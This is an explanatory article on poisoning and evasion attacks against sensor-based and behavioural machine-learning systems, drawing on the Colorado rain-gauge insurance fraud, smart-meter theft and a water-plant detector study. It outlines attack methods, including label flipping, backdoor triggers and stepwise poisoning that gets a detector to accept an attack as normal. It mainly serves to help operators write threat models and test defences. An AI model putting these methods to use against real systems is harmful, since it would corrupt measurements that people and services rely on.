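# Poisoning and evasion attacks on sensor, tracking and behavioural analytics

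## What poisoning and evasion are, and which systems are at issue

Poisoning and evasion are attacks on a machine-learning system through its data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model is wrong in a way the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a running model, without changing the model itself, so that the output is wrong. Both are studied in the field of adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the field. NIST has since flagged an error on page x, which holds the index of attack identifiers, so anyone citing an identifier from the report should check for a correction first.

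Much of the early work concerned systems built to detect malicious activity. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and trace the evasion of spam filters to 2004. Unlike developers of spam filters, most people who build step counters, networks of weather stations or demand forecasts do not expect an opponent, although their models learn from data in much the same way.

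### An activity recogniser, from the wrist to the output

An activity recogniser takes movement readings from a wearable device and outputs what the wearer is doing, such as walking, sitting or sleeping. The readings come from an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes many times a second. The LG G Watch in the public WISDM dataset, which covers 51 people and 18 activities, took 20 readings a second, according to *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026). Research trackers take readings more often. *CAPTURE-24* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) documents every stage of the process for a wrist tracker that takes 100 readings a second, and a smartwatch recogniser can follow the same process.

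An attacker can interfere at the sensor, where the device turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal and the signal into a number. Bhattacharjee and Das's *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications* describes two ways to do this in networked sensors: transduction attacks, which aim electromagnetic interference at the hardware, and firmware tampering. Encryption doesn't prevent either, because the number is false before the device encrypts it. With a wrist-worn sensor, the wearer can falsify the data more simply by shaking the watch or lending it to somebody else.

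The readings then travel to wherever the developer stores them. On the way, Chan and colleagues' software corrects accidental faults by evening out irregular timing and using gravity as a reference to adjust for miscalibrated devices. Many sensor networks also have a gateway that gathers readings from a group of devices, and Bhattacharjee and Das point out that an attacker who takes over the gateway can alter all those streams at once. Employees with access can do the same, as can outsiders who trick an employee into giving up a password.

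A supervised model also needs a correct label for each stretch of training data, which an accelerometer does not supply. The CAPTURE-24 participants therefore wore a camera around the neck that took a photograph every 20 to 40 seconds, and they recorded in a diary when they fell asleep and woke up. Annotators used the photographs to assign activity codes. Before starting, each annotator had to reach a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.8 against a reference set. This test guards against carelessness, but a dishonest annotator could pass it and mislabel data afterwards. The sleep labels depend on participants reporting their sleep times truthfully.

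False labels in a study like this could affect much larger studies that rely on its data. *Reducing Annotation Burden in Physical Activity Research Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes CAPTURE-24 and a sister study in Sichuan, each with somewhat over a hundred participants, as the main source of labelled data for validating activity measurements in the UK Biobank and the China Kadoorie Biobank. Those health studies cover tens of thousands of people.

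Chan and colleagues then cut the recordings into 922,199 ten-second windows. Each window holds 1,000 readings on each of three axes and carries one label from a simplified set, such as "sitting", "walking" or "bicycling". The data sit on a server in this form before training, which gives an intruder another chance to tamper with them. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names sampling, labelling and the data server as the places where an attacker can contaminate a training set.

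Chan and colleagues trained their models on windows from 100 people and tested them on windows from the other 51. This split tests whether a model works on wrist data from people it was not trained on. It cannot reveal poisoning if the attacker has also tampered with the test windows, because the accuracy figure is then unreliable.

In live use, the watch produces new windows and the model outputs an activity for each, but nobody checks these against photographs. An attacker can still tamper with readings at the sensor, in the firmware or along the transmission path, and a false reading now directly affects an output. If the developer later retrains the model on live data, the same false reading also becomes a training record. Vassilev and colleagues describe this route for detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from normal operation.

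### Poisoning

Training means choosing the model's parameters, written θ, so that a measure of error (the loss) is as small as possible on the training set. Zhang and colleagues write the poisoner's task as one optimisation wrapped around another:

choose D_p to maximise L(D_t, θ*), where θ* = argmin over θ of h_θ(D_tr ∪ D_p)

Here D_tr is the genuine training data, D_p is the poison, and h_θ is the loss that the developer minimises. L is the error of the trained model on some evaluation data D_t. In the inner step, the developer unknowingly trains the model on poisoned data. In the outer step, the attacker searches for the poison that gives the trained model the highest error. Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, because each candidate poison requires a new training run, and many attacks don't try.

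Label flipping is the simplest of these. The attacker changes only the labels of training records, for example by relabelling a window recorded while someone was sitting as "standing". Vassilev and colleagues also describe clean-label poisoning, where the attacker controls the readings but someone else assigns the labels. A volunteer who wears the tracker while a research team annotates the photographs would have this kind of control. An attacker with fewer restrictions can alter both readings and labels, or add records that did not come from a wrist-worn tracker.

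A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a quick double flick of the wrist to some training windows and labels them all "walking". The model learns to connect the flick with walking. It still classifies ordinary movement as before, but anyone who knows the trigger can make it output "walking". The attacker needs control over training data to plant the pattern and over live inputs to use it, and Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need both.

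They distinguish all of this from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly. Model poisoning matters mostly in federated learning, where many devices each train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server.

Poisoning attacks also differ in how much of the output they are meant to spoil. An availability attack lowers accuracy across the board. NIST's definition of availability covers reliable as well as timely access to a service, so a watch that displays activities all day but is wrong half the time does not meet it. An integrity attack makes the model produce particular outputs that suit the attacker. Targeted poisoning is an integrity attack that changes the output for a small number of chosen inputs. It can be harder for a defender to detect, because a broad loss of accuracy usually shows up in routine performance figures,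 while a change to one person's output can leave the average almost unchanged.

Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, make a similar distinction for activity recognition. Their random attack flips labels to arbitrary activities, such as sitting to jogging. Their targeted attack flips labels only between similar activities, such as sitting and standing, whose overlapping readings make a wrong label plausible. This use of "targeted" is broader than NIST's because it covers every window of two whole activities. It is closer to what Vassilev and colleagues call subpopulation poisoning, so comparing results across papers requires checking which meaning each paper uses.

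### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a trained model f and an input x whose correct output is y, and looks for a change δ, within some limit, such that f(x + δ) is no longer y. The attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

The right limit depends on the data. In research on images, a person looking at the altered picture usually must not notice the change. That makes little sense for a thousand acceleration values, which nobody looks at. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, lists the constraints that apply instead: the altered signal must stay continuous and within the sensor's range (plus or minus 8 g for the CAPTURE-24 tracker), and it must preserve the links between sensors that move together, such as an accelerometer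 and a gyroscope on the same wrist. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about power grids, where a false measurement has to get past both the operator and the utility's existing error checks.

NIST's terms apply readily to sensor data, and Vassilev and colleagues present their classification as independent of the type of data. Their examples fit sensor data less well, because the common data types they list are images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables, but not series of sensor readings.

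### What the attacker knows and can afford

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, model design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit inputs and see outputs. A watch that displays only the name of an activity reveals less per query than a service that also returns confidence scores. Vassilev and colleagues call intermediate cases gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. These cases are probably common in activity recognition, because anyone can download CAPTURE-24, train a substitute model on it and prepare an attack on that model before trying it on the real product.

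The *Temporal Adversarial Attacks* survey found that most of the studies it covered assume white-box access. The justification for this strong assumption is that it tests a system against the worst case. It also covers adaptive attackers, who know which defence is in place and design the attack to get past it.

An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to its data. Someone wearing a sensor may fully control one stream of readings without knowing anything about the model, while an engineer who knows the model in detail may be unable to alter any records.

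The attacker's budget limits what the attacker can change: the share of training records, the number of sensors, or the size of each change. Bhattacharjee and Das separate the number of compromised devices (attack scale) from the average amount of falsification per device (attack strength), and recommend testing a defence at scales from very small to very large. They object to the habit of fixing a low share of compromised devices and calling it realistic. Five false sensors would be a tiny share of a city-wide network but half of a network of ten. The money an attacker spends is also a poor guide to the scale of an attack. In their account, insiders at Puerto Rico's electricity utility tampered with thousands of smart meters around 2009 using a toolkit that cost $400.

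### One set of meter readings, two tasks

Smart meters record a household's electricity use, typically every 15 minutes to an hour, and send the readings to the utility. One use of these readings is to catch theft. *EnThM* (2026) describes the usual detectors as classifiers trained on customers' past consumption to pick out fraudulent patterns. Another is to forecast demand. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that electricity retailers base much of their pricing and purchasing on such forecasts.

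The theft detector is an example of security analytics, whose task is to find an adversary. Intrusion, malware and fraud detectors are other examples. The demand forecaster is an example of non-security analytics, whose task is to measure, predict or recommend, and does not involve an adversary. The task determines the category, since both systems use the same readings, which may be stored in the same database.

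Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary bad data, which are unintentional and temporary, from theft, which can follow a strategy and last a long time. A forecasting team that cleans its data for dropped transmissions and broken meters has prepared only for the first. A customer who under-reports consumption to lower the bill is evading the theft detector, but the forecaster also trains on the resulting history, which is too low. The forecasting model is then wrong, although strictly speaking nobody has poisoned it, since the customer has no interest in the forecast.

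Some systems belong to both categories. Wang and colleagues describe a theft detection method that forecasts a household's expected use and flags the customer if metered use is considerably lower. Forecasting alone involves no adversary, but here the forecasting model is part of a security system, and someone who gradually lowers the forecast increases the amount that can be stolen without triggering an alarm. The forecasting team may not know that anyone uses its output this way.

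### The families of system at issue

In wearables and activity recognition, the most personal of the non-security systems, the wearer usually controls the sensor. Weather and environmental sensing uses unattended instruments, often outdoors, and its output feeds other models. Many of the load forecasts in Wang and colleagues' review use temperatures from weather stations, so a false thermometer reading can shift a demand forecast even if no one tampers with a meter.

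Position and traffic data come from vehicles, phones and roadside equipment. In the systems that Bhattacharjee and Das describe, roadside units collect vehicle speeds and pass them to servers that manage congestion. An attacker can hide a real traffic jam by raising the reported speeds, or create the appearance of one by lowering them.

Surveys have no physical sensor, and neither do recommenders, which suggest products or videos based on people's past choices. Their data are records of what people did or said, or of what somebody claims they did. An attacker may not need to tamper with a genuine record, because they can instead add a fake participant, an invented account, device or respondent that feeds data to a system pooling many contributors. Forecasts built on human behaviour share some of this vulnerability. *Forecasting* (2020), a wide-ranging review, lists election, retail and airline-demand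 forecasts alongside electricity load forecasts as vulnerable to false data.

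## Writing the threat model for a system that was not built to face an attacker

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and at what cost. Papers on machine-learning security usually cover goals, knowledge and capabilities. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, argue that cost belongs there too, because an attack only makes sense if it brings in more than it costs. The operator of a weather network or a step counter has probably never listed possible attackers, so it is easier to start from people than from algorithms. Five questions cover most of the work:

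1. Who gains if the output is wrong, and in which direction must it be wrong?
2. Which sensors, records, labels or accounts can each of these people touch?
3. What does each of them know about how the system turns data into an output?
4. What would tampering cost them, counting the chance and price of getting caught?
5. Which control already in place would stop them?

Most measurement systems already have checks for broken instruments, but whether these checks protect against an attacker depends on what the attacker does.

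### The Colorado rain gauges

The US government subsidises insurance that pays farmers when too little rain falls. The plan for grazing land and hay works from an index, which the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024) describes. A grid divides the country into cells a quarter of a degree on each side. For every cell and two-month interval, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) supplies a rainfall figure as a percentage of the long-term average. The farmer chooses the intervals and a coverage level, and the policy pays if

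final index < coverage level × expected index.

At 80% coverage and an expected index of 100, payments start when the final index drops below 80. Nobody inspects the grass, so a farmer can have a good crop and still receive a payment.

NOAA estimates each cell's rainfall daily from at least four reporting stations, roughly as an average that gives nearer stations more weight. Suppose four gauges have equal weight and rainfall is normal. If one gauge reports zero rainfall for two months, the index falls from 100 to 75, and a policy with 80% coverage pays out. Real weights are unequal and the set of stations varies from day to day, so the effect of one gauge could be larger or smaller.

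Between July 2016 and June 2017, a group including Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, tampered with rain gauges to make the area look drier than it was. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*).

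Only holders of rainfall-index policies in the affected cells stood to gain, and only from readings that were too low. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), investigators had to take care not to accuse growers who had unknowingly benefited from the same false readings.

Many gauges stood unfenced in open country. In AgWeb's *Rain Robbers*, Jennifer Stark, who ran the weather service's regional office at the time, describes how easy it was to walk up and vandalise them. Jagers' son put a cake pan over the Springfield gauge before a storm and removed it afterwards. The pan did not damage the gauge, which still sent its own transmissions, so checking the device's identity would not have revealed the tampering.

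The conspirators also needed to know very little. They had chosen the insured months themselves, so they knew when low rainfall would pay, and they used a weather forecast to decide when to go out. NOAA does not publish which stations report on a given day. This could have protected the index against someone who wanted to block a single decisive gauge, but this group blocked many. The Colorado Sun counts more than a dozen repair tickets across the two states in April 2017 alone.

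The materials cost almost nothing. The insurance was also cheap, at about $200 in premium for each $2,000 of potential payout, and the government covered roughly half. The farmer's share was due only at the end of the season, when the payout could cover it. By the end of June 2017 the conspirators had collected about $3 million. Years later, Esch and Jagers agreed to pay a combined $3.5 million to settle civil claims and $3.1 million in restitution, which together make up the widely reported figure of over $6.5 million. Only part of that is a penalty, since restitution repays a loss. They also went to prison, for two and six months. A farmhand who had helped them extorted money from Esch for years and then reported the scheme anyway. Accomplices belong under the fourth question, because an attack that needs several people is harder to keep secret.

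As for existing controls, the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index (RI) Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Technology* (2017) lists four steps that NOAA applies to gauge reports:

- One step removes duplicate stations and typing errors, which has no bearing on this fraud.
- Another compares each gauge with its neighbours in a one-degree box and discards it if it differs too much from more than half of them. This should catch one blocked gauge among honest ones. If most of the neighbours are blocked too, the false readings agree with each other and the honest gauge is the one at risk.
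- A third rejects readings more than five standard deviations from the usual value for the day (ten for hurricanes). A dry day in a county that gets 16 or 17 inches of rain a year will pass.
- The fourth uses weather radar to remove false reports of zero rain, mostly from stations run by volunteers. This is the check that best fits the attack.

Public accounts of the case do not mention whether the radar check removed any of the false zeros. If it did, it did not remove enough to prevent the payouts. There were no later controls. The agency that runs the insurance treats NOAA's figures as "conclusively presumed to be accurate", does not alter them, and does not know which stations went into them.

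As far as is known, people noticed the fraud before any automated check did. Weather staff saw storms pass over gauges that recorded nothing, and technicians kept finding damage, but Stark says neither she nor her staff suspected human involvement. Fraud investigators at the Department of Agriculture had meanwhile seen warning signs in the insurance data, and they contacted the weather service in early 2017. The investigators knew of a motive, which the weather service did not, but they had no access to the damaged gauges. Anyone who had already worked through the first two questions would have had a reason to connect the damage with the insurance data.

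The same exercise also identifies attackers who were not part of the Colorado case. A technician with an insured relative could adjust several gauges to read 25% too low. None of the readings would be a false zero, and most would look plausible next to those from neighbouring gauges. This takes more skill than covering a gauge with a cake pan, but it would probably get past all four checks and leave no damage to repair.

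The rainfall index is an automated calculation that uses no machine-learning model. The fraud still documents the part of an attack that comes before the model: a motive, physical access, cheap tools, and controls designed to catch faults. These would have been the same if NOAA had used a neural network to estimate the rainfall. The fraud does not show how easily false data can mislead a trained model.

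Its nearest equivalent in machine learning is evasion, because the false readings were live inputs to a fixed rule. It is also poisoning, to a small degree, if the false readings stay in the archive the agency later uses to calculate normal rainfall. For 2017 the agency used the years 1948 to 2015. One false season at half the normal rainfall would lower a 70-year average by about 0.7%. If a model were trained on only the last three years, the same season would lower its average by about 17%.

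The USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) announced in April that it would take rainfall data for the index from a different NOAA centre, with the grazing-land plan due to switch on 31 August 2026. Farmers will be able to look up the data, and the agency may add stations over time. The announcement does not mention tampering, but two of these changes affect the threat model. More stations would reduce the weight of each gauge. Easier access to the data would help an honest neighbour question a suspicious reading, but it might also help an attacker see whether the tampering was working.

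### An attack detector in a water plant

Designers of attack detectors for industrial plants assume an opponent from the start. In a water-treatment plant, a controller reads the tank levels and operates pumps and valves, while a detector checks the same readings for signs of attack. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies detectors based on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress normal readings and reconstruct them. Such a detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs from the actual readings by more than a set threshold throughout a short period. Operators retrain it on recent data because a plant's normal behaviour drifts.

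The attacker in this study wants to make a tank overflow by reporting a low water level when the tank is full. They control one or a few sensors but cannot enter the protected network behind the controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. The attack is white-box, and the attacker also knows when the operator retrains the detector. Kravchik and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that state-sponsored groups commonly attack such plants. The operator retrains the detector only on readings that raise no alarm, so the poisoned readings must also evade detection.

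The simpler of the two methods starts with a false signal halfway between normal behaviour and the planned attack. The attacker reduces the step until the signal would not raise an alarm, injects it, waits for the operator to retrain the detector, and takes the next step from there. This repeats until the detector accepts the planned attack as normal. The second method calculates how each poison sample would change the trained detector and chooses samples accordingly.

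The researchers simulated seven attacks, each falsifying one sensor, using recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. When the detector processed very short sequences of readings, the simple method hid all seven attacks, using one to eleven poison samples for each. With longer sequences, it hid six and needed up to 39 samples.

Several changes made the poisoning harder. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the amount of poison needed and made many of the attempts fail. Longer sequences also helped, but they lowered the detection score by 2 to 4%. Another defence, tested on artificial signals, ran two detectors side by side, one using short sequences and one using long ones. The larger of two attacks then needed 62 poison samples, compared with eight against one detector alone and five against the other.

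In an earlier preprint, *Can't Boil This Frog*, two of the same researchers, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tried ten SWaT attacks and could hide only four, after making them much smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and lowering the threshold stopped the other.

The size of the attacks probably explains part of the difference. Some of the original attacks pushed a reading to almost twice its normal maximum, while the simulated attacks in the later paper changed it by no more than its full normal range. Neither team tested its poisoning attacks on a running plant. Someone who read only one of these papers could have far too much or far too little confidence in the detector, so it is better to repeat the test with one's own sensors, threshold and retraining schedule.

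### How the two settings differ

The plant detector restricts which data may enter retraining because its designers expected somebody to tamper with the data. The weather network's rules came from experience with typing errors and faulty gauges. Faults usually occur independently and don't shift readings in a direction useful to an attacker, whereas an attacker can falsify several sensors at once and push them all the same way. Kravchik and colleagues point out that spare sensors in plants protect against faults, but that an attacker who can reach one can often reach the others, which sit in the same place and come from the same supplier.

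In many non-security systems the attacker is the person being measured, whereas in the plant the attacker is an intruder and the sensors measure a tank of water. Someone who wears an activity tracker for an insurance discount has every right to wear it, and a survey respondent who wants a particular result has every right to fill in the form. Passwords and access lists cannot keep these people out without also losing their data. The Colorado case falls in between, because the farmers had no right to touch the gauges but had a direct interest in the readings.

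Attackers of security systems must also keep an attack working while they disguise it, a restriction that other attackers often escape. Malicious software must still run after its author has disguised it. A false water level has to mislead the controller into flooding the tank while looking normal to the detector. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this can be very hard for someone who controls only some of the sensors, which is partly why they turned to poisoning. Rainfall fraud, by contrast, works as soon as the index accepts the false reading. Attack results from malware research may therefore understate how much freedom a person with a rain gauge or a wristband has.

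Attacks on non-security systems seem to be much rarer, although few people look for them. Stark had seen no other case of gauge tampering in 31 years at the weather service. Rarity affects how much protection is worth buying, and Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple way to calculate it. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model trained to resist manipulated inputs, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate on normal data. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on normal inputs, then with equally costly errors the two break even at

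z = pA.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model's accuracy has to be less than a hundredth of a percentage point below the standard model's.

Errors are often not equally costly, however. If an error caused by an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same equation gives

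z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With one attack in 10,000 inputs and r = 1,000, the break-even loss of accuracy rises to about 8.6 percentage points. Defending against a rare attack can therefore justify a considerable loss of accuracy if each successful attack does enough harm. The calculation leaves out the computation needed to train a robust model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount.

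Few operators know p, partly because nobody checks the output. A security alert normally goes to an analyst, but a step count, a rainfall index or a demand forecast usually goes straight into another calculation or a payment. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of outputs against carefully established correct answers, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. If 300 randomly chosen outputs include no attack, the true attack rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This only works if the check can detect an attack. For the rainfall index, that would mean using a second gauge or visiting the field, because rechecking the same NOAA figure would reveal nothing.

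Sometimes the person who manipulates the data is in the right. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed sticker that interferes with face recognition when worn on a hat. They treat the wearer as an attacker and suggest countermeasures such as cropping out the sticker. But the wearer may have good reasons to avoid being identified, and so may an employee who leaves a tracking phone in a drawer. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend that companies mark or poison a working copy of their own data so that they can recognise it if somebody steals it. A threat model for a system that measures people should specify whose interests it protects. If people falsify their data mainly to avoid surveillance, letting them opt out may improve the data more than a better detector would.

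The first question, about who gains, also misses some harm because the attacker may not know that the affected system exists. NOAA's gauge data are used for crop insurance, but also for the national drought assessment and soil-moisture forecasts. A false drought in Colorado could therefore affect the assessment and the forecasts, although the farmers had no interest in either. Interference with satellite navigation, whatever its purpose, can corrupt trade statistics that rely on ship positions. To find such harm, the operator has to identify the other users of each data source and ask who might want to deceive them.

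### What practitioners report about access

The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some idea of how often outsiders have the access that published attacks assume. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered an anonymous questionnaire, mostly about a single project. Only 13.7% worked for cybersecurity companies, while 15.5% worked in healthcare and 9.2% in the automotive industry.

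Training data were closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and public in 6.6%. All the conditions for white-box evasion held in 4.1%, and the conditions other than access to the model held in 34.6%.

Attack researchers often assume more than this. Grosse and colleagues used an existing review of 16 poisoning papers, mainly on image recognition, and found that the attacks in 13 of them altered between 10 and 30% of the training data, while those in the other three altered more. They compared this with the share of training data that participants took from public sources, where an outsider might be able to tamper with it. About 30% of participants used no public data, and for another 20% or so it made up less than a tenth of the training data. The 10 to 30% range, which most of the papers studied, was the least common in practice.

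Black-box evasion shows a similar mismatch. Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries to the model, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. Many more allowed either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number.

Despite these figures, small amounts of poison may still do harm, and closed training data may still be unsafe. Some participants whose final training set was closed had collected much of it from public sources. An attack that needs 5% of the data also works where 50% is exposed, so Grosse and colleagues estimate that it could affect about 40% of the projects.

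Self-reports also cover only the routes that the respondent knows about, which matters particularly for sensor data. An engineer at a company that makes fitness trackers could truthfully answer that no outsider can access the training data, even though every reading comes from a customer's wrist. The weather service might have given a similar answer about its rainfall archive in 2016. The survey asked whether third parties could access the data, which is different from whether they produce it. It also asked how easily participants could judge the quality of their training data and whether they would notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

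The sample leans towards Europe and North America, 70 of the 271 participants left some questions unanswered, and the results are not broken down by industry. The results date from mid-2023, and the paper describes them as a momentary picture. They are most useful as a warning against copying an attacker's budget from a research paper. The operator can usually measure the relevant figure directly, for instance by calculating the share of records that come from the largest contributor, from unattended sensors, or from accounts that anyone can open. Fake participants can raise that share in systems that pool data from many contributors.

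### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about whether the attackers in their papers resemble real ones. In 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games, in which the attacker makes a tiny change to a given input, without tying these rules to a specific security problem. A later paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues makes a related complaint in its title, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Many published attacks rely on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the model's error. The Colorado farmers are an example of real attackers who did not compute them.

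*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tests the complaint on a published attack against software that looks for improper access to hospital records. In the attack, a doctor or nurse wants to open a patient's file without authorisation and makes other requests to disguise the access. The attack assumes this person can inspect the detection model and knows at least part of the hospital's access log.

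Eykholt and colleagues put that part at about 30% of a week's log, or 24,749 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 requests in a week and would have to work out the rest. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could bypass the detector altogether. Eykholt and colleagues also criticise reviewers more broadly for demanding near-perfect defences while allowing attackers to skip the steps that would expose them, such as sending the model thousands of odd queries.

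Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most companies can manage with ordinary controls. They rate evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge as realistic, poisoning as unrealistic in most cases, and white-box attacks as impractical, since anyone with that much access has easier ways to do damage. Against poisoning, they recommend a digital signature on each record and its label, so that the company can detect later changes and return to an earlier, clean version. Against evasion, they suggest requiring users to register, adding hand-written rules, auditing a sample of outputs, and retraining regularly so that a prepared attack goes out of date.

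One reply is that testing a defence against a weak attacker proves little. Eykholt and colleagues trace the stricter standard, testing against attacks designed for the defence, to Anish Athalye and colleagues, who used such attacks to break many published defences against evasion. A defence that stops attackers who haven't studied it may fail once someone does. On this view, published attacks matter because they show what a stronger attacker could do, even if nobody has done it yet. The state-sponsored groups that Kravchik and colleagues consider may be able to obtain detailed knowledge of a plant.

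The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. The farmhand in Colorado claimed the tampering had gone on since at least 2010. Prosecutors looked into earlier years but ran into time limits, so the claim remains unproven. If it is true, the fraud went unnoticed for six years before technicians began finding cut wires.

For most non-security systems, the critics seem right about where to begin. An operator who has not considered that someone could put a cake pan over a rain gauge has little use for a defence against gradient-based attacks. But Raff and colleagues' low estimate for poisoning, which they describe as partly a matter of judgement, suits companies that collect and then store data much better than it suits systems whose data come from interested parties. A signature protects a record only after someone has created it, so a false zero from a covered rain gauge could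 still carry a valid signature. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still poison the source.

Regular retraining can also work against the defender. It may spoil an evasion attack prepared for the old model, but if the new training data come from live sensors, it gives the poisoner in the water plant a chance to corrupt the new model.

Raff and colleagues also make an exception for models that a company ships to its users. They consider robust models worthwhile in that case, because a motivated user can take the software apart and study it. The exception covers many wearables, so the maker of an activity recogniser that runs on a watch, for example, should assume that some wearers will have white-box access.

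## Testing how far altered training records can move the model

A threat model limits what the attacker can change, and an exposure test measures how much changes within those limits could affect the model. The operator corrupts a copy of the training data, retrains the model on it and compares the retrained model with the original. An average is the simplest thing a system can learn from data, and it is enough to illustrate most of the test's logic.

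### Fifty false readings in a thousand

Suppose a weather service learns the normal temperature at a site from 1,000 readings centred on 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. An attacker replaces 50 of them, picked at random, with 40 °C. The mean rises to

(950 × 20 + 50 × 40) / 1,000 = 21.

The median, the middle value of the sorted readings, rises only to about 20.3. All the false readings lie above the middle, so the median is now roughly the 500th lowest of the 950 genuine readings instead of the 475th. In bell-shaped data, those two readings differ by about a third of a degree.

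If the service had accepted 50 readings of 1,000 °C, the mean would have jumped to 69 °C, but the median would still have been 20.3 °C. As long as the false readings all lie above the median, only their number affects it. The median is not always safer, because 50 false readings of 22 °C move it to 20.3 °C and the mean only to 20.1 °C.

With 200 false readings of 40 °C, the mean is 24 °C and the median is 21.6 °C. With 400, the mean is 28 °C and the median is 24.8 °C. Once more than half of the readings are false, the attacker can set the median to any value.

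Many common models behave more like the mean. The mean and ordinary regression both minimise squared errors, so a few distant records can pull either one a long way. The damage to the mean grows linearly with the share of false readings. Nobody can work out this relationship by hand for a neural network, so the operator has to retrain the model to find it.

### Running the test

1. Take the budget from the threat model: which fields an attacker could change (labels, readings or whole records), and in what share of the data.
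2. Set aside the test data, and keep them out of the attacker's reach.
3. Train on the clean data and record the error for each class.
4. Corrupt copies of the training data at several shares, retrain from scratch each time with the usual settings, and repeat each share with different random choices.
5. Plot the error for each class against the share corrupted.

Most of the shares tested should be small, because the survey by Grosse and colleagues found that the 10 to 30% range used in most poisoning papers was the least common level of exposure in practice. The percentage also depends on how it is calculated. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) expresses the poison as a share of the enlarged training set, so adding 250 false records to 1,000 genuine ones gives a poisoning rate of 20%, although the false records equal 25% of the genuine ones.

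Training and test data should be split by person rather than by window. Two windows from the same walk are nearly identical, so a random split that puts one on each side makes the clean model look better than it is. If a dishonest contributor's recordings appear on both sides, the test also partly measures the attack's effect on the attacker's own results, whereas the operator usually wants to know its effect on everyone else's. If the threat model includes people who want to change their own results, their later recordings can form a second test set.

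Tests should also corrupt records by contributor, because falsifying every record from one contributor may affect the model differently from spreading the same share of false records across all contributors.

Average accuracy can hide nearly all of the harm. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who trains a fall detector to classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting. If falls make up 1% of the test windows, a model that misses all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. Per-class accuracy before poisoning is just as necessary, because some classes are already weak. In that study, the models confused sitting with standing even when the labels were unaltered.

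### Searching for the worst records

Testing with random corruption underestimates the damage from an attacker who looks for the most harmful records. This attacker faces the two-level problem from the opening section, but may add only a fixed number of false records, with every value in the permitted range. The attacker chooses them to maximise the error of the model trained on the original and false records together.

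In the temperature example, the trained "model" is the mean of all N readings, so raising one false reading by a degree raises the mean by 1/N of a degree, however high the reading already is. An attacker who wants a higher mean therefore gains most by submitting the highest value the system accepts, which is 40 °C if the service rejects everything above that.

Finding the most damaging false records for a model with many parameters requires a search. In the method Jagielski and colleagues use for regression, the attacker copies some training records, moves their outcomes to the opposite end of the range, and trains the model on the original and altered records together. For each false record, the attacker then finds the small change that would raise the model's error most, makes it, and moves any out-of-range value back into the permitted range. The attacker retrains the model and repeats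 these steps until the error stops rising.

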